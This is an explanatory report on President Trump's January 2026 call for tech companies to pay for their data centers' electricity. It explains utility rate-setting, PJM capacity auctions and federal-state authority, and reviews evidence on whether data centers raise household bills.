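# Trump's January 2026 demand that technology companies pay for their data centers' electricity

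## How a data center's costs can reach a household's electricity bill

On January 12, 2026, President Donald Trump wrote that technology companies must "pay their own way" for the electricity their data centers use, so that households do not pay for it. Microsoft promised to do so the next day, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed a week later. A data center is a building full of computer servers. Companies now build the largest ones for artificial intelligence (AI), and these can draw as much power as a city. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a guide for Congress, cites a Department of Energy study that estimates data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

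If households pay for a data center, they do so through the price of each kilowatt-hour (kWh, the unit in which utilities sell electricity) rather than a separate bill. That price results from accounting rules, auctions and official decisions that few customers see.

### What a bill pays for

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines bring it to most homes and businesses. A household's price per kWh covers all three, plus whatever else the regulator allows, such as help for customers who cannot pay. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, puts the average split at 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution.

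A very large customer often connects directly to the transmission system and makes little use of local distribution lines, which is one reason industry pays less per kWh than households. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices* gives average 2025 prices of 17.30 cents per kWh for homes and 8.62 cents for industrial customers, who take power at higher voltages and cost less to supply. So a low price for a data center does not by itself prove a subsidy. The dispute is mostly about generation and transmission, because a big new customer may make new power plants or transmission lines necessary.

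### How a utility gets its money back

Most Americans cannot choose who delivers their electricity. A private utility holds a monopoly over its territory, and in return a state utility commission controls its prices, chiefly through a proceeding called a rate case. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a critical study of this system by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard (2025), describes the steps. The utility files its accounts and calculates its "revenue requirement", which is its operating expenses plus a return on the money it has invested in plants and lines. It divides that total among classes of customers, usually residential, commercial and industrial. For each class, it then proposes a tariff, which is a standard schedule of prices and conditions. Other parties object, and the commission decides. It typically sets new rates every few years.

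The guiding principle is "cost causation," which means that each class of customers should pay roughly what it costs to serve. When one group pays for equipment or power that another group's demand made necessary, the industry calls it cost shifting. There is no agreed way to measure it. A transmission line serves everyone connected to it, and experts disagree about whether to divide its cost by total use, by use at the busiest hour or by some estimate of benefit. Once the commission has fixed the total the utility may collect, a lower bill for one class means higher bills for others. The utility keeps the records, so it has the best information in these disputes. It also earns its profit on what it builds, which gives it a strong reason to welcome customers that require a lot of construction.

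Some large customers negotiate special contracts instead of paying the standard tariff. If the contract price is below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from its other customers in its next rate case. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on such contracts with data centers and found that commissions frequently approved them in short orders with little analysis, often keeping the terms secret. The secrecy prevents anyone from proving or ruling out a subsidy, so these findings are grounds for suspicion but don't measure harm. Martin and Peskoe do document one case, involving a large customer that was not a data center. Duke Energy offered that customer a $325 million discount, and the utility's internal papers contained a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. The papers became public only because a rival power producer sued.

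### An invented example

Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh, at an average price of 10 cents per kWh. A data center then starts buying another 5 billion kWh a year. The new price depends on how much it costs to serve the data center and on whether the data center stays. The last column below shows the effect on a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year. Every row is based on the assumption that the utility averages its costs over all the electricity it sells.

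| Situation | Yearly costs | Electricity sold | Average price | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | 10 billion kWh | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Serving it costs $800 million | $1.8 billion | 15 billion kWh | 12 cents | $1,200 |
| Serving it costs $300 million | $1.3 billion | 15 billion kWh | about 8.7 cents | about $867 |
| The utility has committed the $800 million and the data center leaves | $1.8 billion | 10 billion kWh | 18 cents | $1,800 |

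New demand can therefore raise or lower rates. In this example, rates stay the same if serving the data center adds $500 million in costs, which is 5 billion kWh at the old price of 10 cents. If it adds less, the data center helps pay for existing plants and lines, and if it adds more, older customers help pay for the data center. The result for a real project depends largely on how much spare capacity the grid has. Lawson and colleagues explain that the US grid has plenty for most hours of the year, but planners must build for the few hottest afternoons and coldest nights, and a data center that runs through those hours may need new plants. They cite evidence that prices fell in most of the states where data centers grew fastest but have risen lately in the mid-Atlantic.

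The commission can choose whether to average costs across all customers. At the average rate of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the data center pays $600 million for a service that costs $800 million, and existing customers make up the other $200 million. The commission could instead charge the data center its full cost, 16 cents, and leave everyone else at 10. If serving the data center costs only $300 million, averaging makes it pay about $433 million, and the other customers gain the difference. If it paid exactly its own cost, 6 cents, their bills would not change, so a company that promises to cover its costs is promising less than one that promises to lower bills.

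If a data center leaves or uses much less power than planned, the plant or line built for it becomes a stranded asset, and the debt on it remains. The 18 cents in the table is a worst case, since a real utility would save the fuel it no longer burned and might find another buyer for the power. But a price of 16 cents per kWh does not protect other customers once the data center stops buying power. Unless a contract or tariff assigns that risk to the data center, it normally falls on the remaining customers.

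### How scarcity spreads through a capacity auction

Unlike the utility in the example, utilities in much of the country do not own their power plants. Many states opened generation to competition starting in the 1990s, and utilities there buy power in wholesale markets run by regional grid operators. The largest operator, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

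PJM and several other operators run a market for capacity, a commitment to have plants ready when demand peaks, that is separate from the market for electricity itself. The Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025) describes how the auction works. The operator estimates future demand and adds a reserve margin in case plants fail or the forecast is too low. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. Every accepted seller receives the same clearing price, even those who offered to take far less. Utilities pay that price for the demand they expect to serve and, after some delay, pass the cost on to their customers.

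In a second invented case, a small region needs 100 megawatts of capacity and gets it at $50 per megawatt per day, or $5,000 a day. A data center then adds 5 megawatts of demand, and the only capacity left to meet it is offered at $200. The clearing price rises to $200 for all 105 megawatts. The data center pays the full market price for its share, $1,000 a day, but the older customers' cost for the same 100 megawatts still quadruples, from $5,000 to $20,000 a day.

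State commissions could assign more of that increase to data centers, but Martin and Peskoe find that commissions rarely order utilities to change the formulas. *Politicians scramble on data centers after putting their voters on the hook* (Levy, 2026) quotes Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asking what to do when technology companies "can simply outbid grandma for power in the short run."

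A high clearing price is meant to show investors where a power plant would make money, and new plants should bring the price back down if they can be built in time. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility commission, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) found that permits, siting and equipment shortages were holding back builders in the PJM region, and that a price good for only one year was too weak a signal to attract enough investment. PJM's price had by then risen from about $29 to $325 per megawatt-day over four auctions, and data centers were one of several causes. Until supply catches up, customers pay the scarcity price without getting the new plants.

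Other regions have no capacity auction. In most of the Southeast, for example, utilities still own their power plants and plan new ones under state supervision, and households pay for a shortage through the rate case.

### Who decides

The division of powers goes back to the Federal Power Act of 1935. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which describes itself as an independent agency, regulates wholesale sales and transmission between states. It approves the rules of a capacity auction but does not set the resulting price. State commissions do not regulate every utility. Local governments usually run and oversee their own municipal utilities, and rural cooperatives answer mainly to their members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025).

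The president sets neither retail nor wholesale rates. He can press companies publicly, and the energy secretary can propose rules to FERC, which considers them independently. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did so in October 2025, asking FERC to speed up the connection of large loads, the industry's term for customers with very high demand. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for such customers, and it listed cost shifting among the problems to address. The orders stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026). FERC's chair, Laura Swett, stressed that they left retail rates to the states, the Washington Examiner reported in *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. States also still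 decide who may sell electricity to a data center and where one may be built, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

The boundary between federal and state authority is still unsettled. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, partly because the plan intruded on state powers (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, PJM and other grid operators had filed new proposals (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

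Costs can also reach households because federal and state regulators each control only part of how they are divided. FERC decides how the utilities in a region share the cost of a transmission line, and each state commission must let its utilities recover their share, though it chooses which customers pay. Martin and Peskoe describe a case from December 2023, when PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of power plants and data center growth, mostly in Virginia. Under the federal formula, about a tenth of the cost went to utilities in Maryland, where private utilities charge on average 66% of their transmission costs to households. On those shares, Maryland households would pay some $330 million, partly for lines needed because of data centers in another state. PJM argues that new lines make supply more reliable for everybody, and Martin and Peskoe accept that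 they bring some shared benefit. Still, the result came from two formulas that predate the AI boom, and no official had to decide that Maryland households should help pay to connect data centers in Virginia.

### Ways to make a large load pay

Most of the remedies are in the hands of state commissions and utilities, which usually combine several of them:

- A separate tariff puts very large customers in a class of their own, so that the commission can charge them for the plants and lines they need instead of averaging those costs over everyone.
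- A minimum payment obliges the customer to pay for a fixed share of the power it reserved, whether or not it uses it.
- A long contract commits the customer for a set term, often ten years or more, and usually makes it pay a fee to leave early.
- Collateral is cash or a financial guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer goes bankrupt or stops paying.
- Bringing one's own generation means that the data center builds, buys or pays for power plants to match its demand, sometimes on its own site.

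The utility AEP Ohio proposed a combination of these: data centers would pay at least 90% of the costs associated with their maximum demand for ten years. In the invented example, a data center that left early would still owe $720 million of the $800 million a year, and the other customers would pay 10.8 cents instead of 18. But the protection would end after ten years, and power plants and lines last for decades. Neighboring utilities also objected that if AEP built transmission for data centers that never came, PJM's regional formula would pass part of the cost to their own customers, whom the Ohio contract did not cover.

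Having data centers bring their own generation is the only item on the list that adds supply, so it can ease the auction problem, which a tariff does not address. But the plant must be new, because a data center that contracts with an existing plant takes that power away from other buyers and may raise the market price. New plants are also slow to come online. In one industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite, a quarter of planned data center capacity was meant to use its own power supply, but only about 2% of that announced supply was running by mid-2026.

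When Ohio moved to make data centers cover their costs in 2025, their lobby group, the Data Center Coalition, objected that no industry "should be singled out for disparate rate treatment", according to Lapowsky (2026), in *Big Tech’s Affordability Fight is Finally Here*. The objection has some merit, since utilities have always spread the cost of growth and do not bill a new suburb separately for its power plant. Martin and Peskoe reply that new homes and shops are scattered over a territory, whereas a data center is a single identifiable customer that can afford the infrastructure built for it. Regulators have largely agreed with Martin and Peskoe. By the spring of 2026, more than 30 states had proposed or adopted measures for large loads, as Sadasivam reported in *Data centers are straining the grid*, and Pennsylvania's commission was writing a model tariff for the whole state.

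*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of the research by the consultancy E3, lists how well such terms perform over time among the open questions. A minimum payment or a guarantee is tested only when a large customer cuts its demand or leaves.

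## What Trump said in January 2026

Trump made the demand in a one-paragraph post on his social network, Truth Social, at 6:38 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, January 12. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 06:38 PM EST 01.12.26* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2026) reproduces the full text.

Trump claimed that the average household's monthly utility bills had risen "over 30%" under President Joe Biden, and wrote: "I never want Americans to pay higher Electricity bills because of Data Centers." He said his administration was therefore working with large technology companies "to secure their commitment to the American People" and would have "much to announce in the coming weeks". He thanked and congratulated Microsoft, the first of these companies, which he said would make "major changes beginning this week" so that Americans did not "pick up the tab" for its power. He called data centers the key to an AI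 boom in which the United States was "Number One", but said the companies building them "must 'pay their own way.'"

Trump cited no law or rule, named no amount, threatened no penalty and set a deadline only for Microsoft, though The Western Journal's *Trump Issues Stern Mandate* treated his demand as an order. Harney (2026), in *Trump says tech giants must bear cost of data center electricity*, noted that he did not specify what Microsoft would change. Harney also reported that, before Trump posted, Microsoft had announced its own event in Washington for the next day and asked in a statement "who should bear the cost of critical AI infrastructure". In Microsoft's case, then, Trump was previewing the outcome of talks.

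Trump's opening figure was somewhat too high. Axios' *Power prices are rising* (2026) put the increase in average electricity prices during Biden's term at 25.8%, or 4.7% after inflation, so most of the increase was general inflation. The comparison with utility bills is rough because they also depend on how much a household uses and may include gas or water.

Trump blamed Biden for past increases and mentioned data centers only to say they must not raise bills, without conceding that they already had. About a week later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, denied outright that they had. Wright said on Fox Business that Democrats called data centers the cause of rising prices, and "They're not", according to Mishra (2026), in *Energy Secretary Wright Defends Data Centers*. He presented the companies as eager to pay for grid improvements. The administration could thus ask them for money without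 admitting that an industry it favored had raised voters' bills.

### From paying to building

In his speeches that month, Trump talked more about companies building their own power plants than about who would pay for the electricity. On January 13, he told the Detroit Economic Club that he was "letting them build their own electric plants" and that they would sell any surplus power. He promised approvals in two or three weeks (govinfo, *Remarks to the Detroit Economic Club in Detroit, Michigan*, 2026). At a White House briefing on January 20, he described telling Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos that he would "let you make your own electricity". He said that each of the "massive buildings" was now getting its own power plant and that many of the plants were already under construction (govinfo, *Remarks During a Press Briefing With White House Press Secretary Karoline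 Leavitt*, 2026).

The next day he repeated the offer to executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland: "You can build your own electric generating plants." He said that AI needed more than double the country's current energy and that "we have an old grid system". He promised approval within two weeks, or three for a nuclear plant, and said most companies were choosing oil and gas and a few were choosing coal, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Delivers an Address at the World Economic Forum in Davos* (2026).

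Trump had raised the idea at the same forum in January 2025, when he said data centers would have generators "attached right to their plant" and that the companies "don't have to worry about a utility", DatacenterDynamics reported. He presented it then as a way to build faster. In January 2026 his argument was still about supply. He said AI needed more power than the old grid could deliver and that approvals used to take too long.

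Trump's numbers were wrong. The Department of Energy study cited earlier projects that data centers will use at most 15.3% of US electricity by 2030, which is far from a doubling of national demand. PolitiFact's *Data centers need a lot of energy* (2026) later judged another of Trump's estimates "far too high". Not every data center was building its own power plant, either. In the industry count cited earlier, there were no such plans for three-quarters of planned capacity.

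In the post, Trump said the companies "must" pay, but in the speeches he said he was "letting" them build their own power plants. Many of them wanted to do this anyway because they could not get power fast enough from the grid. He combined the requirement and the permission in his State of the Union address in February, saying that companies had an "obligation to provide for their own power needs" and could build their own plants "so that no one's prices will go up" (Roll Call, 2026). That speech introduced the voluntary pledge that companies signed in March.

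### What "their own way" could cover

In the post, Trump sets two standards. No American should pay a higher electricity bill because of data centers, and the technology companies should pay their own way. A company can meet one standard while failing the other.

A company can pay its own way in the ordinary sense and still raise other customers' bills, as the invented capacity auction in the previous section shows. The new data center there pays the full market price for its capacity, but its arrival raises existing customers' costs by $15,000 a day. To keep their bills from rising, the company would also have to cover that $15,000, or supply enough new capacity to stop the price from going up.

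Trump did not say which costs he meant. The table lists four possibilities, each of which includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the company pays for | What could still raise other customers' bills |
|---|---|
| The electricity it uses, at the ordinary tariff | New plants and lines built to serve it, if the utility averages their cost over everyone |
| The lines and substations it needs | New power plants, and higher prices in the wholesale market |
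| New power plants to match its demand | Higher market prices until those plants are running, and any debt left behind if the company leaves early |
| Any increase in market prices that it causes | Very little, provided that somebody can measure the increase |

People who welcomed the post disagreed within the first week about what the companies should pay for. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, said that data centers would "continue to pay for the energy they use" (Plautz, 2026, *Trump wants data centers to pay for power*). That is the narrowest version of the demand, and "continue" implies that nothing needs to change. Morrone (2026), in *President Trump is Right*, written for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, added the infrastructure needed to connect to the grid. The administration went further on January 16, when it joined a group of governors in calling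 for a special power auction in the PJM region. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* promised "new power plants funded by the technology companies, not taxpayers".

Taken literally, Trump's sentence about never paying higher bills also covers market prices, but he offered no way to calculate a company's share of them. He didn't say how long a company must keep paying, or what happens to a power plant or power line if the company closes its data center. It is also unclear whom he meant by "the big Technology Companies who build them," since developers build many data centers and rent them to the companies whose computers fill them.

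A data center that runs on its own private plant and never connects to the grid needs no new public lines, but it also pays nothing toward the existing ones. In the earlier utility example, a data center that was cheap to serve lowered household bills by sharing those fixed costs, which an off-grid data center could not do. One that burned natural gas would also compete with utilities for fuel.

### Why the demand came then

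Electricity prices were rising faster than most other prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' electricity index rose 6.7% in the 12 months to December 2025, as the business site Quartz noted. Trump had been president for nearly all of that time, so blaming Biden for earlier increases did not explain this one. Before Trump's post, the administration had responded to Democratic senators who blamed data centers by saying the real cause was Biden's "reckless rush to unreliable green energy", according to The Daily Signal.

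Then Republicans lost elections in which electricity was an issue. In November 2025, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the grid. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey, where she had backed legislation to make data centers help fund grid modernization. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates there. Fortune (2025) saw a possible "sleeper issue" for the 2026 midterms in these results, and Bloomberg (2026) later wrote that the data center boom had swayed all three elections. That may overstate the boom's effect, because Democrats campaigned that fall on the cost of living in general, and vote counts don't show how much of voters' anger was about data centers rather than groceries or rent.

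Data Center Watch, a tracking project of the research firm 10a Labs, found that opposition disrupted 20 projects worth about $98 billion between April and June 2025, more than in the previous two years. Virginia Business' *Trump seeks to quell data center rebellion* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, describes the projects as "derailed", while Plautz says "blocked or delayed", so some may still go ahead. In October, Microsoft gave up a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, which may help explain why it was willing to go first.

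The resistance came from both left and right, which made it awkward for Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a national halt to construction, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats were investigating the effect on bills. Conservative activists in Oklahoma were circulating petitions to fire officials who signed secrecy agreements with technology companies, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, until recently one of Trump's best-known allies in Congress, had broken with him partly over AI. Many opponents also complained about water use and local tax breaks, which Trump did not mention in his post.

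With the midterm elections ten months away, Republicans had been privately urging Trump to talk more about affordability, which he had called a "Democrat scam", according to Raw Story's *Trump floats a strange idea for lowering utility costs for Americans*. In Detroit, the day after the post, he promised more plans to "bring back affordability" but then called it a "fake word". Two weeks later, in Iowa, he told the crowd that he was there "because we're starting the campaign to win the midterms" (transcript published by Senate Democrats, 2026).

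### What a president could do about it

Trump could not carry out the promise himself, because he could not order a state commission to raise Microsoft's rate or lower a household's. Quartz said Microsoft's "major changes" might include special tariffs for data centers, contracts to pay for grid upgrades in advance, agreements to use less power when the grid is strained, and on-site generators. All of these depend on some mix of companies, utilities and state regulators.

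Trump relied mainly on persuasion, and he had things to bargain with. Technology companies wanted federal permits quickly, and the federal government owns land it can open to data centers and power plants. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists, among the administration's energy measures, executive orders to speed up advanced nuclear reactors and a July 2025 plan to simplify permits for energy projects. These measures can save companies time, which may be worth more to them than cheap electricity when they are racing to build data centers.

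Fortune (2026) called the three-week federal approval for nuclear plants "an extraordinary deal", but states still decide where a plant may be built, and the equipment is still scarce.

Trump could also press regulators and grid operators. His administration had already asked FERC to speed up large connections, and on January 16 it tried to push PJM toward the special auction. The White House does not run PJM, so AP's *White House and Governors Pressure Grid Operator to Boost Power* (2026) accurately called this an attempt to "pressure" the operator.

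The federal government has some direct power over electricity supply, and using it can raise household bills, apart from any effect of data centers. The climate group Evergreen Action, a committed opponent of Trump's energy policy, complained on the day of the Detroit speech that Trump had repeatedly intervened to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned retirement, at ratepayers' expense (Evergreen Action's *Trump Heads to Detroit as Michigan Families Face Soaring Utility Bills* (2026)).

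### First reactions

Two days after Trump attacked "Koch" in Detroit as an opponent of his tariffs on imports, Morrone endorsed Trump's demand on behalf of Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by Charles and David Koch. Morrone wrote that some decisions by developers and utilities had left ratepayers with the cost of new electricity demand, and that companies with this much capital could reasonably pay for their energy. But Morrone called the policy "only a step in the right direction", because charging the right customer does not create more electricity. Morrone wanted laws that would let companies generate power on their own sites or buy it from new suppliers separate from the public grid, and pointed to the DATA Act, a bill by Senator Tom Cotton that would allow such suppliers.

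Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought that Microsoft's plan removed "a major headache" for the administration but might slow construction, and he predicted a "continuous back and forth battle" between the two sides, Quartz reported. Ma and Tang (2026) took nearly the opposite view of the wider demand in *Trump says he’ll make tech firms pay for power. They’d love to*, writing that the companies were already looking for power from every source they could find. Both views can be true, because a company short of electricity may gladly pay for a new plant and still resist paying for everyone else's higher prices.

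Some critics thought the demand came too late. Gizmodo's *Trump Claims He and Microsoft Have a Solution* remarked that the increase Trump said he never wanted seemed to have happened already. Others distrusted a promise that no one could enforce. Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch told Plautz that communities should not depend on "the goodwill of industry" and that a moratorium on new data centers was still necessary. Jones also found it "fanciful" that technology companies would manage to cover the full cost of what utilities build, because utilities profit from building and recover the cost from customers. This is a real obstacle, though a tariff that assigns the cost of new lines to data centers would address at least part of it.

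Liang Min, who directs an energy research program at Stanford University, questioned how much the demand could help households, even if every company complied. Min told Plautz that utilities had to replace and strengthen old equipment anyway. "Bills would go up even without data centers," Min said. Min recommended welcoming data centers, making better use of the existing grid and letting the centers' payments help cover the repairs.

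## Do data centers raise household bills?

Nationally, data centers do not appear to have raised household electricity rates through 2024, and they may have lowered them slightly. In the PJM region, they have added to customers' costs through the capacity market since June 2025. Most forecasts show increases over the rest of the decade. Storms, fuel prices and aging equipment explain much of the increase so far, so Liang Min was also right that bills would rise without data centers.

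### National prices through 2024

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), the best-known national study, compared price changes across states and looked for what had changed alongside them. It comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds. Hledik (2026), of the consulting firm Brattle, told a National Academies forum in *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* that retail prices had, on average, risen only as fast as inflation. States with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases than the rest, though Plautz notes that households in those states did not necessarily see lower costs.

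Part of the explanation may be that a state's average price covers all its customers, and industry pays about half as much per kWh as households do. Suppose a state sells equal amounts to households at 17.3 cents and to industry at 8.6 cents, for an average of about 13 cents. If industrial sales double, the average falls to 11.5 cents, although neither group's price has changed.

The comparison between states also cannot establish cause. Developers prefer places where they expect power to stay cheap, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them.

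In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to solve both problems. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its money from utilities, and utilities profit from new demand. The study covers 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and avoids the averaging problem by using only what households paid.

To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers needed something that influenced where data centers were built but was otherwise unrelated to electricity prices. They chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which usually run along interstates. They assume that, among states in the same region with similar populations and economies, the length of highway planned in 1947 affects today's electricity prices only through data centers. They then measure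 how prices differ with the part of data center growth that the highway plan predicts. Economists call a factor used this way an instrumental variable.

By this method, each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. Watten and colleagues calculate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 reduced the average household's rates by 6%. When they use only data from those years, the estimated effect is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%.

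The evidence that data centers did not raise rates is stronger than the evidence for either figure. In the full sample, the highway plan is a weak predictor of data center growth, and the range of plausible effects is wide. Doubling capacity might lower rates by 1.4% to 12.1%. A simpler comparison of states within each region, which did not use the highway plan, showed almost no effect, and a test of year-to-year changes showed none. Because the highway plan never changes, the method cannot fully rule out the influence of other lasting differences between states. None of these tests showed that a state's own data centers raised its household rates.

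Watten and colleagues also looked for cost shifting in general. They found that residential prices within a state tended to fall slightly when business demand grew, whereas widespread cost shifting would raise them. This average cannot rule out individual bad deals, such as the Duke Energy discount that Martin and Peskoe documented.

Their explanation is the one behind the cheap-to-serve row in the earlier utility example, and they add that new equipment has tended to produce power more cheaply than old equipment. In Virginia, data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, yet household prices there rose at about the average rate.

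### PJM's capacity auctions

The data in these national studies end before June 2025, when the first expensive PJM auction took effect. Lahvis and colleagues report that the price rose roughly nine-fold in one step, from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets and is funded by fees on their users, has estimated how much of the cost came from data centers. It recalculated each auction without data centers' existing and forecast demand and compared the total payments. For the first expensive auction, it attributed $9.3 billion of $14.7 billion to data centers, RTO Insider reported. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to them in the December 2025 auction and $6.3 billion in the one held the following summer. Subtracting these three auctions from the monitor's totals for all four gives the figures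 for the year starting in June 2026.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

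Price caps kept prices in the last three auctions from rising as far as demand would have pushed them, so the falling percentages do not show that data centers were becoming less important. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have cost another $9.9 billion, according to the monitor.

Households pay only part of the $29.4 billion, because businesses and data centers also pay. Power Magazine reported PJM's caution that auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own their plants or buy under separate contracts. Customers start paying for each auction only when the year it covers begins, so by December 2026 they had paid for the first year in the table and half of the second.

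Much of the money is for data centers that did not exist when PJM bought the capacity. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion. PJM's forecast of peak demand had grown by about 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 megawatts of that growth to data centers. If some of these data centers never open, other customers may end up paying for capacity that nobody needs. This is a real possibility, since Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities in the region have already lowered their forecasts for large loads.

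Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they say they rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own energy model and gives the method behind the estimate only to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because if PJM's rules make capacity look scarcer than it is, each new data center will raise the price by more than it should.

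Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total cost of wholesale power in PJM from January through July 2026 at $116.53 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh), and at $106.05 without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions. The difference, $10.48, is 9% of the total and slightly over 1 cent per kWh. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $105 more if its utility passed the cost on evenly. The true effect is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out whatever data centers add to energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) noted.

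### Other causes of higher bills

PJM's wholesale costs rose 46%, or about $37 per megawatt-hour, between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Of that increase, about $24 came from energy itself, $11 from capacity and $1 from transmission.

Winter weather caused a large part of the increase in energy prices. In January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern hit, wholesale power cost $191 per megawatt-hour, compared with $85 in March. Higher prices for fuel and other power plant supplies accounted for about 35% of the rise in energy prices in the first half of the year.

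Another 45% came from a pricing rule for overloaded transmission lines. When no power plant can relieve an overloaded line, PJM may let the flow exceed the line's limit and add a penalty to the price to signal a shortage. The penalty is normally based on a value of $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics objects that PJM often triggered the rule by lowering a line's limit without enough analysis to justify it. Among the highest-voltage lines involved, most of the overloads came during the storm, but on May 26 lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were overloaded for several hours. Data centers therefore probably caused some of the increase in energy prices too, though Monitoring Analytics has not estimated how much.

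Outside PJM, the causes of rising prices vary by region. Plautz reports that the Berkeley researchers found causes including spending on transmission and distribution, recovery from natural disasters, and changes in natural gas prices. California's average prices rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and its data centers grew slowly relative to its demand. Nationally, electricity rates grew 5.2% a year over the same period while core consumer prices grew 5.8%, according to Watten and colleagues.

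Data centers can also affect fuel prices, which makes the causes harder to separate. Watten and colleagues estimate that power plants serving data centers burned about 2% of the natural gas used in the United States in 2024. They expected this to have little effect on the price, because exports connect US gas to a much larger world market. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz pushed US export terminals to their limits. Once the terminals are full, extra demand at home affects the domestic price more.

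New Jersey shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a bill increase. Average bills in the state rose between 17% and 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute the rise only "in part" to the capacity market. New Jersey's utilities buy their power in PJM's markets, so price increases in those markets affect households more directly than they would in states where utilities own most of their plants.

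### Wholesale prices and forecasts

Bloomberg's September 2025 analysis was much more alarming than the national studies. It examined wholesale prices at thousands of points on the grid and found that, in some areas near data centers, a month's electricity cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. However, 2020 was a poor baseline because the pandemic had depressed demand and prices. Data centers also tend to be near large cities, where other demand is high and lines are crowded, so a price increase near data centers does not prove that they caused it. Wholesale prices are also only part of a household's bill.

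The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that wholesale electricity prices could rise by as much as 50% if data centers' demand doubles in five years, Sadasivam reported. Generation makes up about 58% of the average price, so a 50% increase would add at most about 29% to a typical bill, assuming utilities passed all of it on.

The consulting firm ICF, which advises energy companies, forecast that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026). The forecast covers all growth in demand, including demand from electric cars and factories. Spread over four years, the low end is about 3.6% a year, slower than rates rose between 2021 and 2024. The high end is almost 9% a year, which would be a serious increase even after inflation.

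*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, a November 2026 study of Texas by Zhou, Xia and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how the cost would reach households. The researchers are engineers at Oregon State University and the Department of Energy's National Laboratory of the Rockies. They placed 371 Texas data center projects, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, on a model of the state's grid. They used the model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines that could serve the projects. They then calculated wholesale prices with and without the data centers, using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

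In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kWh. About 1.12 cents of that came from higher wholesale prices and 0.52 cents from charges for new transmission. With the other years' weather, the total increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

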